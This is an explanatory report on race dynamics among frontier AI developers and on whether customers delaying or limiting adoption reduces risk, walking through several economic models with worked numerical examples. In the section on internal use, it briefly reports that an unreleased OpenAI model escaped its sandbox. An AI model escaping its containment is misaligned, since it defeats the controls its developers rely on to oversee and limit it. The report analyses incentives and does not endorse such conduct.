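# Competition among AI developers, and whether customers should slow adoption to manage risk

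## Developers, customers and what slowing down can mean

The developers of the most capable AI systems compete for customers, scarce staff and the advantage of being first. Their customers are the companies, public bodies and individuals who buy these systems and decide how soon to rely on them. Either side can slow down. A developer can hold back its research or a finished product, and a customer can wait to buy a system, or buy it and restrict what it may do. People who argue about "slowing down AI" often mean only one of these actions, and evidence about one may have little bearing on the others.

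The products are general-purpose AI models, which learn from very large collections of data and can then write, code, answer questions and operate other software. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models at or near the highest level of capability. An adopter (or customer, or buyer) is anyone who uses a developer's AI. Many adopters now buy agents, which are AI systems that take actions over many steps, in software or in the world.

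The debate stems from a worry that competition leaves AI developers less time for safety work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, states that the pace of development "can create pressure to prioritise speed over risk management". It does not estimate how large this effect might be.

### From training to use

For example, an insurance company might want an agent that reads claims, writes to policyholders for missing documents and proposes payments.

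A developer first trains the model behind that agent in its data centres, using a huge body of text, images and other data. An automatic procedure adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to reduce its mistakes. Further training, called post-training, then fits the model to particular kinds of work. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Only the developer directly decides whether to start or stop training. Investors can withhold money and governments can pass laws, but the insurer has no say and probably does not know that the model exists. A developer that stopped training larger models could still have a more capable system a few months later. During 2025, a growing share of the gain in capability came from post-training and from giving finished models extra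 computing power when they are used.

A developer's own staff can use a model before its release, for instance to write code and run experiments, and the risk starts with this internal use. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, so keeping a model from the public does not make it harmless. The developer can restrict internal use, but outsiders cannot unless a law or a contract gives them the right.

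Testing overlaps with internal use. Developers check the model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and for unreliable behaviour. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage risk as their models improve. A framework can set a level of ability at which the company commits to stronger safeguards. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI cited its own threshold for cyber ability among its reasons for slowing down in August 2026. Such risk management remains largely voluntary, although a few regulators have begun to make parts of it a legal requirement, so outside evaluators can delay a release only where the developer or a law lets them. Siegler (2026) noted in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the White House had a plan in August 2026 to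 vet frontier models before their wide release. Extra time for testing also provides only limited certainty, because performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice.

Developers release models in two main ways. With a closed model, the developer runs the system on machines it controls and sells access over the internet. It can admit a few customers first, tighten restrictions later, or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the trained weights "for anyone to download and run" (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*). After that, the developer can no longer delay access or recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards more easily.

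Another company often sits between the developer and the insurer. According to Siegler, Microsoft and Amazon want to be "routers" that direct customers to whichever model suits their task and budget, including models made by other companies. A claims software company might likewise build a model into a product the insurer already pays for. Such a middleman can hold back a new model for a year or switch it on overnight, and the insurer may hardly notice either.

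The insurer decides last, and can decline the agent, test it on a hundred old claims, let it draft letters but not send them, or authorize it to pay small sums. A policyholder whose claim the agent misreads has no way to delay the process at any stage.

### The leading developers in December 2026

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, sell the strongest publicly available models, and these models are close in ability. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) scores models on an index that gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general questions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the index with 65 points (*Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second on its release in November, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The order depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases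 on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. The order also changes quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on the research group Epoch AI's index in October (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026), and by 11 November Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record. The developers of open-weight models are behind these three companies. They include Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in China, and Meta and Amazon in the United States. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the score of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December was one that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. For Amazon's Ergo, the gap was 177 days. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model trailed by six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).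 All these figures compare public models, and the companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

With gaps this short, rivals can overtake a developer that waits one quarter. Fear of rivals is therefore reasonable, but the short gaps don't show how a company responds to that fear.

### Race dynamics and related terms

"Race dynamics" refers to how the fear of being beaten by rivals affects how fast and how carefully each developer works. In a similar way, two newspapers with the same story might each print it tonight without making the last phone call needed to check it, because each suspects the other will print it tonight.

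In a race to the bottom, rivals each cut safety because the others might. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes how this can happen among AI companies. One company trims its safety tests to release sooner, which improves its expected market position and worsens its competitors' positions, so they trim their tests too. The companies end up roughly where they started relative to one another, but each invests less in safety than it would have preferred. A company that wants to hold out has trouble making a believable promise to do so, because its shareholders may push it to cut corners once a competitor pulls ahead. This argument is based on incentives, not on measurements of how much testing any AI company has dropped.

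Fierce competition seldom ends this way in the drug industry, which Grey and Segerie discuss. Drug makers also gain a great deal from reaching the market early. But regulators demand extensive safety tests before a drug goes on sale, a company that cuts corners risks rejection and enormous damages, and patients, doctors and insurers prefer medicines with a track record. Grey and Segerie judged in 2025 that AI mostly lacked these mechanisms.

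In a race to the top, by contrast, rivals copy one another's safety practices because customers, staff or regulators reward them. Restaurants, for example, keep their kitchens cleaner where they must post an inspection grade on the door, because diners avoid places with a C. This depends on diners being able to understand the grade. Grey and Segerie note that AI buyers struggle to evaluate safety and may put features and performance first, which makes it harder for customers to discipline developers.

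An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the one who chose the action. In the insurer's case, a wrongly refused claim is an externality for the policyholder, at least until a complaint or lawsuit makes the insurer bear the cost. If one insurer publishes an honest account of how its agent failed, every other insurer benefits by learning from it. Developers also gain when their competitors improve their security, and each would rather let the others pay for it. Economists call this free-riding, and it leads companies to spend less on safety than would be best for everyone together.

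Leakage is the share of a buyer's restraint that is offset when other buyers use more or a rival developer supplies the product instead. If ten insurers each put off buying an AI agent, and other firms buy six that they would not otherwise have bought, leakage is 60 per cent. Leakage also occurs when a hospital refuses an unsafe product from one developer and then buys an equally unsafe one from another, which changes its supplier but does little to reduce the risk.

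### Four ways of going slower

The phrase "slowing down" covers four different decisions, two of them open to developers and two to customers.

| Decision | Who makes it | What goes on in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing research | Developer | Sales and use of existing models; research at rival companies |
| Delaying release | Developer | Internal use of the new model and further work on it |
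| Postponing adoption | Customer | All the developer's activities; use by other customers |
| Adopting with limits | Customer | Use within the limits; payments to the developer |

A developer can slow research and delay release at the same time. OpenAI did both in August 2026, when it paused some internal work on its Astra model and postponed the wider release, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). A company that delays only the release can keep using and improving the model internally, and the gap between what it has and what outsiders know about may grow. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. It therefore requires slower research. A company that finishes a model at full speed and then withholds it for three months has not paced its development, although it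 may have spared the public some harm.

Customers' ways of slowing down differ at least as much as developers' do. An insurer that postpones adoption gives up the agent's benefits but avoids its errors while it waits, and it can watch what happens to competitors that went ahead. An insurer that adopts with limits gets some of the benefit now, usually through use-case screening, which means deciding separately for each proposed use whether to allow AI, and with what permissions and checks. The insurer might let the agent read every claim and propose every payment, but require a clerk's approval before any money moves. Calling this slowing down is a bit of a stretch, because the insurer may sign on the first day of sale and pay the full price, and the developer's income, which helps pay for the next model, may be no smaller.

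### Two questions for the evidence

A developer's speed doesn't show whether competition has made it less careful, since a company may work fast and test thoroughly. A direct test would compare the same developer with and without a close rival, but nobody can arrange that with real companies. Outsiders mostly see release dates, published frameworks and announcements, and developers have commercial reasons to keep other information to themselves. The reasons for a delay are just as hard to determine. Siegler, who compared the mood of August 2026 to a caution flag in a motor race, noted that there was no formal agreement to slow down and that cynics might explain the companies' restraint as a way to keep newcomers out, a way to cut expenses before going public, or the result of a shortage of computing capacity.

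Whether customers reduce risk by slowing adoption may depend on whose risk one means. The risk to the customer is fairly easy to study. The insurer can count wrong payments with and without the clerk's approval, and compare the savings with the clerk's wages. The effect on third parties is harder to judge because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. A policyholder gains nothing from the insurer's caution if the overworked clerk who handles the claim makes more mistakes than the agent would have made. Waiting for proof also carries risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may adopt useless or harmful measures if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. A cautious buyer is in much the same position.

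Of the three, the race among developers is the hardest for a customer to influence through its purchasing decisions. The insurer's restraint affects that race only if the developer loses enough income, or hears the same condition from enough buyers, to change its plans, and if other customers or rival developers don't make up the difference. When a buyer merely waits, the developer can't easily tell whether it is concerned about safety or finds the price too high. Stating a condition, such as an independent test before purchase, at least tells the developer what would win the sale.

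## Formal models of developers racing

Formal models let economists compare how careful a developer is with and without rivals. Economists specify what each developer wants and what it can choose, then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. They usually start from the concern, shared by Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, that firms competing for market leadership will neglect safety. Whether the concern holds up in a model depends on details such as the size of the prize for being first and whether developers can observe one another.

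### The first model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models a race that later economists still take as a reference point. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and some number μ, then chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions. If the winner chose 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

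A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who builds the AI, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that slightly reduces its precautions becomes slightly more likely to overtake a rival, which is worth more to it the greater the enmity, e. The drawback is a slightly higher chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. With n equal teams, each wins only one time in n, so the drawback shrinks as teams join, and each team reduces its precautions further. The gain and the drawback balance when precautions equal μ/(en), or at full precautions if that number is above 1. With μ and e both at 1, the risk of disaster is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five.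 Halving the enmity between the two teams removes the risk.

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information increases the risk of disaster. For two teams with e at 1 and μ at 2, which means that ability counts for more than cutting corners, their formulas give no risk if the teams know nothing, a risk of one third if each knows its own capability, and 42 per cent if everyone knows everything. In the last case the leading team takes only as many precautions as its lead over the second team allows, so a narrow lead, like those among today's leading developers, is dangerous.

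Adding teams raises the risk in most versions of the model, but not all. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks. If capability also matters much more than risk-taking, adding teams lowers the risk because a weak team is less likely to win.

The weakest assumption is that each team chooses its precautions once, one team wins, and the race ends. Real developers keep releasing new models and can react when a rival becomes more or less careful.

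### More firms, and racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models the same tension as a budgeting problem. Firms compete to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe but delays the firm in reaching it.

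The economists first consider spreading the same total resources over more firms. Each firm then devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end badly. The reason is much the same as in the older model. A firm with many rivals is unlikely to win, so most of its safety spending would protect against an accident it was not going to cause, while any extra speed raises its own chance of winning and lowers its rivals'.

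Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues define the critical market size as the number of firms above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative. Firms in their model race even when the market is larger than this. In an account of the paper by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

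This would explain why some heads of AI companies call for regulation and warn about the technology while investing billions in it. A rule that binds every developer removes the pressure to keep up. The cynical explanation, that established firms want to keep newcomers out, fits the behaviour too. The model gives no way to tell the two explanations apart, because in it, having fewer firms improves safety and also benefits the firms that remain.

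In this model, a firm can sometimes benefit from slowing down, provided its rivals believe it will. If one firm credibly commits to spending more on safety, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A publicly funded project that put safety ahead of speed could have a similar effect on private firms.

Limits on computing power are less dependable. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but it reduces the danger below the critical market size and increases it above. When there are few firms, more resources let them do safety work alongside capability work, so a government cap on computing power would delay AGI but could also make it more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

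These models depend on an enormous prize for whichever developer finishes first, and that is their most doubtful assumption. Today's leaders are so close together that the second and third to finish may also profit well, in which case a firm has less reason to take risks. The assumption of a fixed pool of resources is also doubtful, because a new competitor usually brings its own investors and data centres.

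### A worked example

This example is our own and is simpler than the published models. Each of n firms puts a fraction x of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. Its chance of winning is its share of the total speed. With probability x, the winner causes a disaster that costs every firm D. Otherwise the winner earns V and the others earn nothing.

A firm that raises x wins more often, but it is less likely to collect the prize when it wins, and it adds to the risk of losing D. To find the equilibrium, differentiate the firm's expected payoff with respect to its own share, then set all the shares equal to x. After multiplying through by nx, this gives

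V(1 − 2x − (1 − x)/n) = Dx

and therefore

x = V(1 − 1/n) / (V(2 − 1/n) + D).

The table shows the results when V and D are both 1. The last column assumes that the other firms carry on exactly as before.

| Number of firms | Share put into speed, which is also the disaster risk | Expected payoff from racing | Expected payoff from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | −0.25 |
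| 5 | 29% | −0.14 | −0.29 |
| 10 | 31% | −0.24 | −0.31 |

With five firms, each expects to lose 0.14 by racing and would have been better off if nobody had started. Leaving the race is worse, because a firm that leaves gives up its one-in-five chance of the prize and still suffers if another firm causes a disaster. If the remaining four adjusted to its departure, the risk of disaster would fall only to 27 per cent. But if all five halved their speed together, each would keep the same chance of winning, the risk would fall to 14 per cent, and each could expect a gain of 0.03.

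When only two firms are racing, one can gain by promising alone to slow down. Suppose it binds itself to put 10 per cent into speed instead of 20. The other firm's best reply is to drop to about 15 per cent, and the risk falls from 20 to 13 per cent. The first firm's expected payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.22, and its rival, which promised nothing, expects 0.38. The promise has to be binding, because once the rival has slowed down, the first firm would do better to go back up to 18 per cent. With five firms, the same promise leaves the firm that makes it worse off. If it halves what it puts into speed, the other four change theirs by only about one percentage point, and its expected loss grows from 0.14 to 0.16.

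The directions of these effects are more reliable than their sizes, which depend on the values chosen for V and D. If each firm's loss from a disaster were ten times the prize, five firms would run a risk of 7 per cent rather than 29. The example also assumes no penalty for delay itself, so a firm without rivals would put almost nothing into speed.

Even the deterrent effect of a worse disaster depends on the model's setup. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that the size of a catastrophe does not deter a race. The loss appears in every firm's payoff, so it cancels out when a firm decides when to deploy. In our example, a larger loss does deter racing, because a careful winner is less likely to cause a disaster. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about whether a single developer believes its own care changes the odds.

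### How much of the pressure comes from the contest

A developer might hurry because it wants income sooner, because others bear most of the risk it creates, or because it wants to beat its rivals. Gan separates these motives in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). In the model, three developers each divide their computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. The model covers the period from when AI automates machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. During that period, a catastrophe can occur at a rate Gan calls the hazard. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the hazard from then on, so reaching the end of the period later is usually safer.

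Gan's central quantity is a hurdle, the amount by which one more month of delay must reduce the accumulated hazard before a developer will accept the delay. (A hazard of 1 per cent a month for a year gives about an 11 per cent probability of catastrophe.) If all three developers moved together under one rule, the only drawback of waiting would be that their rewards came later. Gan discounts future rewards by 0.25 per cent a month, so the three would accept any extra month of delay that cut the accumulated hazard by at least that much.

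A developer that decides for itself sets a higher hurdle. It counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, since the rest falls on its two rivals, so it requires three times as large a reduction, which adds 0.5 percentage points to the hurdle. It also stands to lose the commercial prize. In Gan's model, a developer with a one-year lead over two level rivals has a 55 per cent probability of winning the prize, against one third if all three are level. Competition for the prize adds another 7.5 points, for a total of about 8.3 per cent a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

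| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers, speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

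How much of the risk the contest explains depends on which motive one removes first. In the table, removing the contest alone takes the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, which is nearly all of the improvement from removing both motives. If each developer first had to count all of the hazard it adds but still competed for the prize, the risk would fall to 33 per cent, and removing the contest after that would account for only 39 per cent of the total improvement. The order matters because the two motives multiply each other. A developer that ignores two thirds of the danger gives three times the weight to everything it gains from speed. Averaging over both orders, Gan attributes 65 per cent of the gap in risk to the contest.

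One developer's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all three. If one of them cuts its research to 0.06 per cent, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. Extra safety work also loses part of its effect, because developers respond by doing more research. When Gan makes every developer spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 per cent, they raise research to 75 per cent, and the risk falls only to 54 per cent. For the same reason, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that audits safety without limiting speed, does not slow the race in this model.

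Open research could slow developers to the same pace as a common rule. In Gan's model, if every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each one's research would move all of them closer to the danger, so they would choose to slow down. In practice, publication is delayed and some work stays private. Published findings also reach foreign competitors, who are not in the model.

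The weakest point is the source of the numbers. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 50 per cent research share is an assumption. Gan worked out how strong the contest would have to be for developers to choose that share. The 7.5 points are what remained after Gan subtracted the other two motives, not a measurement. When Gan repeated the exercise with a 25 per cent probability of catastrophe, the hurdle for a racing developer dropped from 8.3 to 1.7 per cent a month, and the contest explained less than half of the gap in risk on average.

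The common rule is also hard to take literally, because it would have the developers put almost no computing power into capability research for nearly six years. And it maximizes the developers' joint payoff, not society's, since Gan leaves out the benefits to customers and the losses to everyone else.

### When developers can keep to a slower pace

Gan's developers choose one research share and stick to it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can respond to each other by changing speed at any moment, anywhere from a pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g that is slower than a firm's full speed. A disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits is possible only when the more advanced firm is above the threshold. In this model, pacing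 means developing at exactly speed g.

A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own technology improves and shrink at a rate β as its rival's does. The outcome depends on how the risk of disaster compares with what a firm can gain from speed. Fudenberg and Koh measure this risk by an "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would give endless racing the same value as it has under the actual, changing risk.

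If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. Racing moves them forward faster than pacing by 1 − g, and each step forward is worth α − β when both take it, so at this risk even two firms acting together would prefer to race. If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm in the lead would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. The pacing strategy remains an equilibrium.

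Between these two values, the firms may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other. In one of the paper's numerical examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the middle range runs from 0.5 to 1, and the hazard is 0.9. Two level firms that start at the threshold would each get 0.40 from pacing forever and about 0.34 from racing, measured against their initial rate of profit, so both would rather pace. But a firm with a slight lead gets 0.3396 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, and 0.3448 if it races at once. This small difference is enough to make the leader race if it expects its rival to keep racing.

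The threat of a permanent race can sustain the slower pace. Each firm keeps to the threshold as long as the other does, and races forever once the other departs from it. When the risk stays below the upper value, this threat works if and only if each firm prefers permanent pacing to permanent racing. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because firms gain less by racing ahead. More patient firms also find it easier because they give more weight to the later dangers of a race.

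Secrecy weakens the threat. If a firm's new models stay internal for a time L before the rival can see them, a firm that breaks away builds a lead of (1 − g)L before the rival can respond. If g is one half and L is six months, the lead is worth three months of full-speed work, and the rival cannot recover it even by racing at full speed. In the middle range, therefore, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. Below that range openness does not help, and above it pacing can survive any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain from admitting an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with employee-like access who would report on internal progress before release.

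This result is compatible with the older finding that information is harmful, because the two models involve different uses of information. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once, and all they learn is how close the competition is. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see a rival speed up and respond. Publishing a ranking of the leading models would show developers how close the competition is, and an evaluator inside each company would also let them see when a rival speeds up.

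*Racing to Ruin* (2026), a companion paper by the same two economists, assumes that a firm that stops development can never restart. When the risk is high, each firm would stop if it knew the other would too. If each immediately sees when the other stops, and they have no other uncertainty, competition advances the technology only to a limited extent. If they are slow to detect this, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Every equilibrium also ends in disaster if each firm thinks it too likely that the other will never stop, whatever happens. Quick detection does not fully solve the problem, because it also tempts each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped first.

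In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, both firms know where the safety threshold is and how dangerous it is to cross it. This is probably the model's weakest assumption. Developers can't measure anything like this today, and a firm that thinks the risk is low may race while its rival thinks pacing is in both their interests. The version with hidden AI models also leaves out the risk from internal use, because in that version an AI model creates no risk until it is released.

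### What the models can and cannot establish

The models are good at showing which incentives are enough to produce a result. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues prove that firms may run a race with a negative expected value without being reckless or mistaken about the danger, so saying that no company would endanger itself is not a sufficient answer. Fudenberg and Koh show that fear of being overtaken does not always make restraint futile, even when no government enforces it.

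Economists can't tell from these models alone how strong the incentives are, and they can't always tell which direction they point. Polborn (2025), who also co-wrote the AGI model, had earlier analysed a contest in which an unsafe activity destroys all the players if it crosses an unknown threshold. The danger in that contest requires at least two competitors, but additional competitors make everyone less reckless. Adding firms has the opposite effect in the AGI model, although both models are reasonable descriptions of a race. A regulator deciding whether to allow a merger would need to know which one is closer to the truth.

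Gan's calibration shows that the model's results depend heavily on facts nobody has established. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent, the model's developers will not put half their computing power into research, however strong the contest. Surveys of AI researchers, which Gan cites, give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent. Gan reasonably replies that the figure for development at full speed should be higher than a general estimate, but the right number remains unknown. A developer might also race simply because it thinks the danger is small, and outsiders could not tell this from its speed.

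Customers hardly appear in these models. Gan's developers earn income from them, but that income is not part of the payoff that guides the developers' choices, so a buyers' boycott would change nothing in the model. Fudenberg and Koh's firms earn more whenever their technology improves relative to their rival's, whatever buyers think of its safety. Customers could still matter if their decisions made it less valuable to be first. In our example with five firms, halving the prize V lowers the risk of disaster from 29 to 21 per cent. In Gan's model, the risk falls from 75 to 49 per cent when the prize makes up a quarter of the industry's final value instead of half. Neither calculation includes buyers who delay adoption. If all buyers waited a year and then bought from whoever had finished first, the prize would be about as large as before.

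## Formal models of when to deploy or adopt

A buyer can have good reason to wait even if its delay doesn't affect the race among developers. By waiting, it may learn things about a product that nobody knows yet, and that knowledge is most useful when an early mistake would be hard to undo. Economists call this benefit the option value of waiting. They have modelled it for whole economies and for developers deciding when to launch, and they disagree about how often it justifies delay.

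### What a year's wait is worth

Suppose an insurer can save 10 a year for three years by letting an AI agent settle claims. There is a 10 per cent chance that the agent has a hidden flaw, which would cost the insurer a total of 150 if it adopted the agent now. If the insurer waits a year, it will find out whether the flaw exists, perhaps because researchers test the agent or other insurers report problems.

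Ignoring interest, adopting now saves 30 but carries an expected loss of 15, so it is worth 15. Waiting gives up a third of those savings but is worth 18, because the insurer then has a 90 per cent chance of saving 10 in each of the remaining two years, and otherwise does not adopt.

Small changes in the assumptions reverse this result. Adopting now would be better if the chance of a flaw were below about 7.7 per cent, or if the flaw cost less than 120. It would also be better if the insurer could switch the agent off after a year with a loss of only 50, which would make immediate adoption worth 23. Waiting is better only if the insurer learns something during the year, since otherwise it would be worth only 5.

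The insurer may also bear only part of the loss. If it pays 60 of the 150 and its policyholders bear the other 90, adopting now is worth 24 to the insurer and waiting is worth 18. It therefore adopts, although waiting is better for the insurer and its policyholders combined. With that split, it would adopt at once whenever the chance of a flaw was below 25 per cent. A court or regulator could correct this by making the insurer liable for more than 120 of the 150.

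### Gradual adoption across an economy

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to every industry at once. Each industry starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a disaster. If a disaster comes, some of the industries that have already switched will be unable to switch back, and the harm grows with the power of the technology. They give the example of chatbots in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after they had clearly harmed learning.

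An industry should switch once

extra output now > μ × λ × η × (loss if it is stuck after a disaster).

Here μ is the current probability that the technology will eventually cause a disaster, λ is the rate at which the disaster would arrive in that case, and η is the probability that the industry could not switch back. Every year without a disaster lowers μ, so the industries with the least potential for harm switch first and the more dangerous ones follow as μ falls.

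In a numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20 per cent initial probability of disaster, an average wait of 20 years before it strikes, and a 50 per cent chance that an industry is stuck with the new technology. The damage ranges from one to five times an industry's output. If the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, the best path reaches full adoption in about 40 years. If it grows 1.8 points faster, the best path takes almost 60 years.

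A technology that improves faster can take longer to spread, because the damage it could do also grows faster and because future output becomes so large that a few years' delay matters less. This delay occurs mainly in dangerous industries. When the economists' numbers are put into their condition for adoption, the safest industries start using the slower-improving technology after about 18 years and the faster-improving one after about nine. Where the potential damage is smaller than an industry's output, faster growth always speeds up adoption.

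These decades are a poor guide to how long a company should wait to adopt an AI system in 2026. In the example, the new technology starts out as good as the old one, so an industry that waits loses nothing at first and little for years. A company that could halve the cost of a task today would lose far more. The order of adoption is the more useful result, and it supports something like use-case screening, in which companies adopt the least harmful uses first.

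Without regulation, firms in this model switch too early because they ignore part of the damage. Industries may also switch in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A single tax on all uses would slow everyone down but leave the order unchanged. A separate tax for each industry could correct both problems, though the government would need to know a lot about the damage in each. A simpler rule would let low-risk industries choose when to switch and bar the others from using the technology until a set date.

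### Learning through use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed no matter how many industries use the technology. They acknowledge that early use might teach people more, which changes the answer considerably. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover harm only by using AI. (This is Joshua Gans, not Li Gan, whose race model appears in the previous section.) In his two-period model, if AI is harmful, the probability of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that adopts it, so adoption by a tenth of the economy gives a one-in-ten chance of discovery and full adoption makes discovery certain.

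Suppose society can withdraw AI once it finds harm. Let b be the benefit in each period, d the damage if AI is harmful, μ the probability that it is, and δ the weight on the second period. Full adoption at the start is then worth

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b.

With b at 1, d at 5 and δ at 0.9, this is positive if μ is below about 32 per cent. Without learning, adoption would be worthwhile only if μ were below 20 per cent. When μ is between 20 and about 32 per cent, society should accept an expected loss in the first period to find out whether AI is safe.

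If adoption is irreversible, learning makes both optimists and pessimists more moderate. With the same numbers and a 15 per cent chance of harm, learning lowers the best level of adoption from 100 per cent of the economy to 73 per cent. At a 21 per cent chance of harm, where the expected benefit is slightly negative, learning raises the best level from zero to 47 per cent.

Gans compares these results with "lab learning", in which tests reveal harm without any real-world use. The table shows how each kind of learning changes the best level of early adoption, compared with having no way to learn.

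| How people discover harm | Adoption can be undone | Adoption cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | More | Less if the expected benefit is positive; more if it is slightly negative |
| In the lab | No change | Less if the expected benefit is positive; otherwise no change |

Neither kind of learning suits every use. Gans thinks lab tests work well where real conditions resemble the test, as with drugs or buildings, and less well where people change their behaviour in response. For example, a test might show that AI makes schoolwork harder to assess and students less motivated, but not reveal the benefits of personal tutoring, which might take years to appear.

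A small trial can be better than both waiting and full adoption if it produces good evidence. Suppose the insurer learns nothing by waiting, but can try the agent on a tenth of its claims for a year, with a tenth of the savings and a tenth of the possible damage. The trial is worth 17.5 if it is sure to reveal the flaw, compared with 15 for adopting everywhere at once. If it has only a one-in-ten chance of revealing the flaw, as Gans's assumption implies, it is worth about 7. That assumption is too pessimistic for common mistakes, since a modest trial would quickly reveal an error that affects one claim in fifty. It is more realistic for rare failures, or for those that happen only when many companies use the same agent.

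Insurers can free-ride on one another's trials, though, and if they all wait for someone else to go first, nobody learns anything.

### Launching too early or too late

Developers have a similar choice between launching a finished product and testing it for longer. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two developers over two periods. A developer that launches in the first period learns for certain whether its product is safe and, if it is not, pays compensation and withdraws it. One that waits can run tests, which may miss a flaw, and watch what happens to its rival. Because the two products rely on similar methods, a flaw in one makes a flaw in the other more likely. The first to launch a safe product keeps more than half the market when the other developer launches.

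The model can produce a race to the bottom even when tests are perfect and a launch teaches the developers nothing extra. For example, let a safe product earn 1 per period from the whole market and an unsafe one cost 9. Each product has a 12 per cent chance of being unsafe, the correlation between the two risks is 0.5, and the first mover keeps 80 per cent of the market. The formulas of Choi and colleagues then give these expected profits for one developer:

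| | Rival waits | Rival launches now |
|---|---|---|
| Launches now | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Waits | 0.47 | 0.22 |

Each developer earns more by launching now, whatever its rival does. Both therefore launch and expect a payoff of 0.37, although each could have expected 0.47 if both had waited. If the chance of a flaw rises to 14 per cent, a developer wants to launch only if it expects its rival to, so both may still launch for fear of missing out. At 16 per cent, both wait.

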